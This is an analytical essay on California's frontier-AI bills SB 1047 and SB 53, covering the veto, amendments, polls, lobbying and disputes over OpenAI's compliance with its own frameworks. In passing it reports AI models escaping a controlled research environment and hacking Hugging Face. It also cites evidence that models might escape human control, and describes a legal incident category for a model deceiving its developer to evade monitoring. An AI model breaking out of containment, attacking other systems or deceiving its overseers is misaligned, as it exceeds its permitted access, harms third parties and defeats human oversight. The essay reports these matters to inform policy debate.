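Proof that the executives were self-interested would be a reason to give their warnings less weight, but it would not be evidence of safety, just as a bootlegger's profits do not show that alcohol is harmless. The executives were also not the only people with money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it had investments in nearly 100 AI development firms.

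### Belief, knowledge and interest

Even a sincere signature on the Statement on AI Risk shows only what the signatory believed, and other people with similar expertise believed the opposite. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly attacked claims that AI threatened extinction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. A survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi measures expert opinion more systematically than a list of signatures. The median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent, which is high enough to worry about but is still an opinion.

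People usually give more weight to a statement that damages the speaker. Similarly, American courts can admit an absent witness's earlier statement if it was so harmful to the witness's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The reason is that a warning is informative to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

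An example with invented numbers shows how much an executive's incentives matter. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. An executive who would lose money by giving a warning has an 80 per cent chance of giving one if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. Hearing the warning should raise the legislator's estimate to about 31 per cent. Suppose instead that warnings attract investors, so the executive has a 60 per cent chance of giving one even if the danger is not real, and still an 80 per cent chance if it is. The warning should then raise the estimate only to about 13 per cent.

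The calculation assumes that the executive can tell whether the danger is real. A statement against interest is good evidence of honesty, but an honest person can be mistaken. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, acknowledged this to The Markup: "Sometimes the people who are worried will turn out to be wrong."

Altman's "lights out" remark is weak evidence by this standard. He named no product, date or probability, and the remark implied that his company was working on something of enormous importance. Signing the Statement on AI Risk also did an executive little harm. Clark's speech was mixed. An investor might have welcomed his belief that the technology would go "farther even than anyone is expecting", but he also admitted that developers could not get their systems to behave appropriately "even today", which is an awkward thing to say about a product one sells.

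A company sacrifices more when it warns about its own model and delays something valuable as a result. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its safety framework. Kahn reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Calling the risks "critical" may impress customers, but leaving computers idle is expensive, so the pauses are hard to explain as advertising. Executives also take a risk when they support a law that would bind their own company, as do current employees who publicly contradict their employer, like some of those who asked Newsom to sign SB 1047.

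### Evidence beyond the warnings

Legislators could also examine the evidence behind the warnings, starting with companies' test reports. These reports describe what testers tried on a specific model and what happened, so outsiders can question the method or repeat part of the work. Wiener cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and Clark relied on Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5. But companies choose their own tests and decide what to publish. Outside evaluators such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute reduce that problem, although they depend on companies for access.

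The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, brings such findings together. Yoshua Bengio leads its international panel of experts. An interim edition, published in May 2024, three months before the final votes on SB 1047, set out the evidence for different risks and described where experts disagreed, including over whether people could lose control of AI. A legislator could learn more from this edition than from the one-sentence statement the executives had signed. An opponent might question Bengio's neutrality because he had endorsed SB 1047. But the report gave readers the evidence to check his panel's conclusions.

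Legislators had no major incident to examine in 2024, but they did by the summer of 2026. Kahn recounts that in July of that year, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. The company responded by monitoring its models' reasoning more fully during training and evaluation, and by introducing test environments that would make it harder for them to reach the internet.

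In the break-in, a frontier developer's models attacked another company, and SB 1047 dealt with cyberattacks as well as weapons. The break-in killed nobody, and it isn't evidence about biological weapons. Lofgren could fairly call the evidence thin in August 2024, but two years later a legislator worried about autonomous cyberattacks could cite the break-in instead of relying on an executive's forecast.

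## Why did Newsom veto SB 1047 after accepting its premise?

Newsom accepted that frontier models might cause a catastrophe and that California did not have to leave the subject to Congress. Wiener had spent much of 2024 defending both points, but Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. By then it was also milder than the version its critics had attacked that summer, because Wiener had rewritten much of it in August.

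### What the final bill required

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care against critical harm would have considered the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of companies building similarly powerful models, so industry practice would partly have set the standard.

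SB 1047 would have required developers to write the protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they were following it. The protocol would have had to describe their tests and the conditions under which they would fully shut a model down. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, so a company that released its model openly would not have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to publish a copy of the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

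The bill required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and to record the tests so that others could repeat them. Besides the annual outside audit, it required a senior executive to sign a statement about the model's risks each year. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

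The bill protected employees who reported to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike the rest of the bill, this protection also covered models below the size threshold.

The Attorney General could sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction. Developers could be fined for unsafe practices only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fines were still 10 and 30 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave much smaller figures of $50,000 and $100,000, but those were the limits for cluster operators, not developers.

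### Anthropic's bargaining and the August amendments

Several of these limits were concessions, many of which Anthropic had asked for. The company tried to change SB 1047 instead of defeating it. In a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised its support if the legislature made all the changes it wanted. It cited Amodei's Senate testimony for the view that AI systems would probably become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. It did not believe private companies had "adequate incentives" to manage the danger themselves.

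The main disagreement was about when the state should step in. The July version let the state sue a developer over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic thought this was too rigid while the best precautions were still a research problem. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, it had found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months drafting the policy. Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but letting them decide what went into it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

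Anthropic compared AI with a laptop. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would not blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that the developer had a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

This proposal fits awkwardly with the company's warnings. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects to be around to pay, and no damages could make up for an attack that killed thousands of people. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting sceptics choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but the public would also be at risk. Its better argument was that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions.

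Wiener accepted part of the proposal. Calvin explained the changes on behalf of the Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares them with Anthropic's requests.

| Provision | Before August | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | A protocol of the company's own design, which courts would judge after a catastrophe | Reasonable care, with the protocol's quality as one factor |
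| Fines on developers | Possible without any harm | Before harm, only for a missing, ignored or misrepresented protocol, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Only after harm or an imminent threat, apart from some whistleblower violations |
| Frontier Model Division | New regulator | Remove | Removed; an existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
| Penalty of perjury | Applied to compliance certificates | Remove | Removed |
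| Uniform pricing by developers and cloud providers | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Customer checks by cluster operators | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad | Limit to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Still broad, with fewer duties for contractors |

Wiener also strengthened parts of the bill. It now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state, and it made the agency's rules for auditors binding. To help people who adapt open models, he added a permanent exemption for anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

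On 21 August, the day OpenAI came out against the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom about the amended version. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The bill seemed to Anthropic to be about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden. He particularly valued the requirement to be honest, because some developers still had no safety protocol and nothing prevented the others from misleading the public about their test results. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and that ambiguous audit rules might distract from safety.

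Amodei thought AI might enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years. He wrote that although the federal government might in theory be best placed to deal with it, he doubted that Congress would act in time. But he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Anthropic's letter was better evidence that the bill was workable than anything the executives had said in 2023, because the company would have had to comply with the bill and had already tried a similar policy on its own products. But Anthropic's support was cautious, and Newsom could read the letter as a list of unresolved problems.

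### What Newsom accepted and what he rejected

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wanted safety protocols, proactive guardrails, and severe, "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. National security had been OpenAI's leading argument against the bill. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His stated reasons for the veto therefore did not include doubts about the warnings or the view that only the federal government should regulate.

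Newsom himself had made a mild appeal to such warnings two weeks earlier. At a San Francisco conference held by the software company Salesforce, he described a "deep sense of responsibility" to address extreme concerns about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him adding that "even the biggest and strongest promoters of this technology" had such concerns. He did not name any of these promoters.

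After the veto, Wiener repeated in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks to be "real and rapidly increasing". But Newsom had already conceded that point, and the warnings gave him no reason to prefer this bill over another law.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also thought it might hold back useful innovation.

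Newsom also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As a result, he argued, the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Finally, he wrote that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he presumably meant a study of how AI's abilities were developing. He contrasted the bill with guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and with his own agencies' work on threats to critical infrastructure. He also mentioned more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which he said dealt with "specific, known risks". He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

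### Do his objections justify a veto?

If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to regulate both, but the veto left both unregulated. Newsom's worry about false security is a reason to have no bill only if SB 1047 would have led people to neglect other precautions that would have done more good than the bill, and he gave no reason to expect that. He may reasonably have feared that a flawed law would make it harder to pass a better one later, but he did not say so.

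Newsom did identify a real limit of the bill. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the developers' duties to a model that cost less than that to train from scratch, however dangerous it was. The legislature could have fixed this with an amendment.

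Supporters of the bill did not believe that Newsom's real reason for vetoing it was that it covered only large models. The newsletter thezvi, in a line-by-line reply to his veto message, argued that he would have been even more likely to veto a bill covering more models. On 17 September, according to the law firm Covington & Burling, Newsom had said he was concerned about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Less than two weeks later he faulted the bill for leaving out small models. Astral Codex Ten, another newsletter sympathetic to the bill, noted that opponents had demanded guarantees that the rules would apply only to large companies, and that supporters had gladly given them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticised SB 1047, did believe Newsom's statement that he wanted to regulate AI in future, and was alarmed by the prospect of rules for each use.

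Newsom's complaint about uses makes sense for harms such as biased hiring, where the danger depends on what decision a system is making, but much less sense for weapons. The same general-purpose model can answer a shop's emails and advise someone who wants to make a pathogen, and that person will not follow California's rules for high-risk uses. The developer can test the model and add safeguards before releasing it. SB 1047 also would not have burdened basic functions in the way Newsom implied. It would have placed no duties on the shop, and the developer would have had to test the model and guard against critical harm however its customers used it.

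Newsom's point about evidence is stronger. Wiener had justified the threshold with a forecast based on the growth of computing, and Anthropic had described safety practices as a matter of ongoing research. Lofgren and Eshoo had told the Speaker of the Assembly that the standards and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Wiener replied to Newsom that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill and that it was absurd to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. He named no study, so his response to a request for evidence was an appeal to authority.

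Still, SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted by requiring developers to record their tests, report incidents and publish their audits. A lack of evidence is a reason to hesitate before banning a model's release, because the state might ban the wrong one. It is also a reason to require testing and disclosure, which Newsom vetoed along with the ban.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that a late amendment excluded foundation models below it. A small, specialised model is therefore outside SB 53 for much the same reason it was outside SB 1047. Newsom's signature on SB 53 suggests that his argument about false security did not decide the 2024 veto. He may have found a crude threshold more acceptable in a law with lighter duties, but that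 argument concerned the models a law leaves out.

### The votes and the polls

Newsom's veto went against both the legislature and public opinion. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced an Assembly vote of 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a Senate vote of 29 to 9 in its next press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. News reports and commentators often repeat these figures, which differ slightly from the legislature's official counts, perhaps because members adjusted their votes after the roll call.

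On either count, the bill had passed the Senate with more than the 27 votes needed to override the veto. The Assembly would have needed 54, five or six more than had voted for the bill. An override was arithmetically possible because 15 members had not voted, but *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that it would have been unusual.

Supporters often cited a David Binder Research poll of 800 likely voters in California, in which 77 per cent favoured the bill and 66 per cent did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund was sponsoring SB 1047, commissioned the poll. Another sponsor's organisation paid for a national survey in September. According to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), four in five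 registered voters wanted Newsom to sign.

Polls paid for by a bill's sponsors deserve some suspicion, because most people know little about a bill beyond what the question tells them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, addressed this by writing a survey with Ball. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 per cent of California voters still supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten. The sponsors' wording may have added to the 77 per cent, but it did not create the majority. The results are better evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety rules than that they had a view on injunctions or the cost of audits.

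### Lobbying, Congress and the governor's own account

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying state officials in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that sum covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. It also excludes September, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

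The venture capitalists' association, NVCA (2024), also warned in an August letter of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation and the state's economy. On 6 September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. It agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical" but complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Those complaints were largely out of date, since Wiener had replaced the promise of reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a standard that depends on whether the developer was at fault. Newsom likewise praised the bill's aim and rejected its method, but he did not repeat the coalition's objections to liability, shutdown or customer checks.

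Some critics suspected that Newsom vetoed the bill to repay donors. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including the investor Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against being recalled as governor, according to the Los Angeles Times. Astral Codex Ten reports that Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047, but it relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Donations of this size probably gave the donors access to Newsom, but nobody has shown that they led to the veto. Newsom had also gone against the industry that year by signing a law to limit "addictive" social media feeds for children, despite opposition from two technology trade groups.

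Opposition from Newsom's own party may have made the veto easier. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, wrote to him on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Some observers suspected Pelosi's motives, because Wiener was interested in her seat and might have had to run against her daughter, but her motives would not explain why Newsom agreed with her.

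Newsom's veto message may show the members' influence. He wrote of guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her 7 August letter to Wiener, though it is ordinary enough that this could be a coincidence. Even if he did borrow it, he rejected another of Lofgren's main arguments, that California should defer to Congress.

Newsom's public remarks in September are probably the best guide to his thinking. He told the Salesforce conference, "I want to maintain our dominance," and he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" on California's AI industry. He had listened backstage to two leaders in the field argue opposite sides of the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of a bill like SB 1047 could depend on "who the last person on the call was".

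Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a similar explanation: few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, and after hearing so many companies call it dangerous, they might have decided that a veto was safer. If so, the companies' expertise worked against the bill. Supporters had asked officials to trust AI developers' warnings of catastrophe, but officials could not test those warnings themselves, nor could they test the predictions of damage to innovation that opponents asked them to accept from many of the same people.

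This account also fits how Newsom handled the bill before it reached him. Wiener complained that the governor's office had offered no input while the bill could still be changed. That same weekend, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, and said he had offered amendments to it that the other side had not accepted. If the size threshold had been his main objection to SB 1047, he could have asked Wiener for a different one.

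On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help develop "responsible guardrails" for AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written an article against SB 1047 and whose start-up had backing from Andreessen Horowitz. The others were Tino Cuéllar, a member of a national committee on the ethics of computing research, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom promised to return to the subject with the legislature in its next session.

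## Does SB 53 write developers' own commitments into law?

The three academics Newsom had asked for help the day he vetoed SB 1047 published their final report on 17 June 2025. At that point SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but within a month Wiener had used the report to expand it into a successor to SB 1047. He and the bill's sponsors argued that the new provisions only wrote developers' existing promises into law. That argument had been weak for SB 1047, which went well beyond what companies had promised, but it is stronger for SB 53, largely because the newer bill requires less of developers.

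### The California Report

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the group. Its lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, reviewed a draft in March 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill.

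Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The authors accepted the demand for evidence but defined evidence broadly. Because the science of testing AI was still immature, they thought legislators should weigh forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that had already occurred. They also recommended policies that would generate new evidence, treating limited knowledge of a danger as a reason to make developers disclose more.

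They called their approach "trust but verify". The state would draw on developers' expertise, but developers would have to publish information about their systems, and outsiders would need ways to check it. They recommended outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They thought companies were not disclosing enough, because the industry had "not yet coalesced around norms for transparency".

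The authors cited companies' test reports as evidence that the danger was growing. They wrote that even in the three months since their draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that models might escape human control. Frontier companies' "own reporting", they wrote, revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". The passage is reproduced in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

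This was better evidence than a signature on the Statement on AI Risk, though legislators who relied on it were still trusting the firms they meant to regulate.

### An argument built on promises

On 9 July 2025, the day Wiener announced the expanded bill, one of its sponsors, Encode AI (2025), wrote that SB 53 "codifies voluntary commitments previously made by the largest AI developers", and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk, Wiener's office wrote that the same four companies had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

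Another sponsor, the Secure AI Project, went further, calling the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter excerpted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators were more careful in the law's opening findings, where they declared that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

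Executives' warnings played a smaller part than they had in 2024. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned the Statement on AI Risk in a single sentence, after several paragraphs on experiments. The Senate's analysis of SB 1047 had mentioned it three times. The Secure AI Project still noted that large developers "themselves warn" of serious risks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Wiener's press release that leaders of major AI companies agreed that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future.

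### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", a developer that has trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The bill places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

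A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

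Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller company has to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can put all this in a system card, which companies already tend to publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but must explain the removals as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

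The public will see less of two other kinds of document, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident qualifies if it fits one of these descriptions:

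- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

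The special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who was eligible.

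That criticism is partly right. The new provisions don't protect an engineer outside the safety staff who reports a danger that involves no illegal conduct. But SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, so the general law also protects an engineer who reports that.

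Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

Summaries of SB 53 give different effective dates, and the statute doesn't specify one. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026, which fits California's usual rule for new laws. 1 January 2027 appears several times in the statute, but as the deadline or starting point for the state's own reports.

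The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, before Wiener added the transparency duties, so the vote does not show unanimous support for them. Senate staff recorded an Assembly vote of 45 to 7 on 12 September, before the official roll call was available, but Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, gives 57 to 7. Eight senators voted against the final version on 13 September.

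### Matching the promises to the clauses

The table sets promises from the White House and Seoul commitments beside the closest parts of SB 53.

| Promise | Closest duty in SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Publish and comply with a framework that describes thresholds and safeguards | Close; the law adds a penalty for not following it |
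| White House: publish a report on each major new model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | Publish a transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Close for catastrophic risks; weaker for other limits |
| White House: test major new models before release with help from independent experts | Describe how the company assesses models and uses outsiders; disclose how far outsiders took part | Partial; a company may disclose that no outsiders took part |
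| White House: restrict access to unreleased model weights | Describe the security practices that protect them | Partial; the company chooses the level of security |
| White House: "work toward" sharing information with governments | Report critical incidents within 15 days and send summaries of internal risks | The law is firmer |
| Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model beyond the company's own thresholds | Describe how risk assessments affect the decision to release a model | Weak; the law contains no ban |

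The last row shows how SB 53 works. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen until outside experts have tried and failed to defeat the model's safeguards. In 2024 the company could have skipped that test and faced only criticism. Since January 2026 the Attorney General has been able to sue it for not following its framework. The company could still avoid the lawsuit by deleting the promise before releasing the model. It would have to publish and justify the change, but nobody in state government has the power to reject the justification.

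SB 53 therefore makes companies keep whatever version of the Seoul promise is in their current frameworks, but it does not write the promise itself into law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

Several duties match no promise in either set. The companies had not promised to protect whistleblowers, to justify changes to their frameworks, to meet a deadline for reporting incidents, or to pay if they misled the public about catastrophic risk. Wiener's office said the duty to report dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model was the first of its kind in the world, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the bill codified existing commitments.

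The law also leaves out much of what the companies promised the White House. It does not require them to share information with one another, reward outsiders who find flaws, study bias or build AI to fight cancer. A separate California law covers another omitted promise, marking AI-generated content. Most of the other omitted promises would be hard to enforce or have little to do with catastrophes, but a ban on releasing models above a danger threshold, which the law also lacks, is central to the bill's subject.

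"Codifies" thus fairly describes the duties to publish a framework and report on new models. It is misleading for the law as a whole, which adds duties nobody had promised and omits the strongest promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* more accurately describes the law as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into "public accountability".

### What the September amendments removed

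The version of SB 53 in the Assembly committee's July analysis would have let outsiders check more of what companies published. It would have required large developers to have annual independent audits from 2030 and given whistleblower protection to contractors, including the outside specialists who test models. Companies would also have had to describe their protocols "in specific detail," publish their assessments of internal risks, and explain why they released any model that posed a catastrophic risk.

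By the September hearing, all of that was gone. Wiener had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Committee staff wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

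Most of these cuts were to verification measures, which left the bill more reliant on trusting developers. Staff pointed out that the audits had matched the California Report's emphasis on independent evaluation. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes gave the law a measured endorsement when Newsom signed it, saying in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

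### Where the companies stood in 2025

Anthropic supported the bill and agreed with the sponsors' description of it. In a letter that Assembly staff reproduced, the company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Winshell reports that Anthropic also gave technical help with the bill. The letter is good evidence that developers could carry out the duties, but the bill is likely to suit Anthropic because the company helped shape it.

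OpenAI's position was less clear. In its August letter to Newsom, it had asked California to count commitments made elsewhere as compliance. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the company is not on the Senate's or the Assembly's list of registered opponents. OpenAI appears to have tried to avoid the state's requirements rather than campaigned to defeat the bill.

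Meta was mildly favourable to SB 53. Its spokesman Jim Cullinan said in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the company wanted regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and that the bill was "a step in that direction".

Most of the opposition came from trade associations. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter, these three groups said a $1 million penalty was too much for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the reports on internal risks.

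The groups' main objection was that the law singled out large companies. They cited the California Report, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek could build an influential and potentially risky model. This is a sound criticism of the $500 million line, and the legislature conceded in the bill's findings that it might have to regulate smaller companies later. But the groups were now basing their argument on "the very real risks" of models that the bill left out. In the passages staff quoted, they did not deny that large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

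### Can a law that repeats promises change anything?

If companies already publish frameworks, a law requiring them may produce only paperwork. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting could become "a mere administrative formality", with large developers filing quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. The statute addresses part of this complaint by letting a company choose another reasonable schedule, but it does not ensure that anyone will learn much from the summaries.

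Supporters replied that companies can withdraw their promises. Anthropic wrote that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". In April 2025 OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under SB 53 the company could still make such a change, but it would now have to publish its reasons.

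The first dispute over compliance came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI had classed the model as high risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous".

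If that reading was right, OpenAI had broken no promise. But the case exposes a weakness in a law that holds companies to documents they write themselves. A company is easier to sue over a precise promise than a vague one, so the law gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness. The "specific detail" wording that Wiener dropped from the July version would have made vague promises harder to write.

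A second accusation concerned a more clearly worded commitment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards included risk tiers.

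OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical". This assessment may be an adequate substitute for the cyber tier, but it is a poor one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If OpenAI did not carry out the assessments in its new framework, it apparently failed to comply with that framework. If it did carry them out, the law required it to summarise the results when it released the models.

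These are still the allegations of one group, the Midas Project, which had registered its support for SB 53 in 2025. But outsiders could make them only because OpenAI had to publish a framework that could be compared with its system cards, so turning a promise into a legal duty had a real effect. It is less certain whether the duty deters anyone, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

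### The incident that nobody had to report

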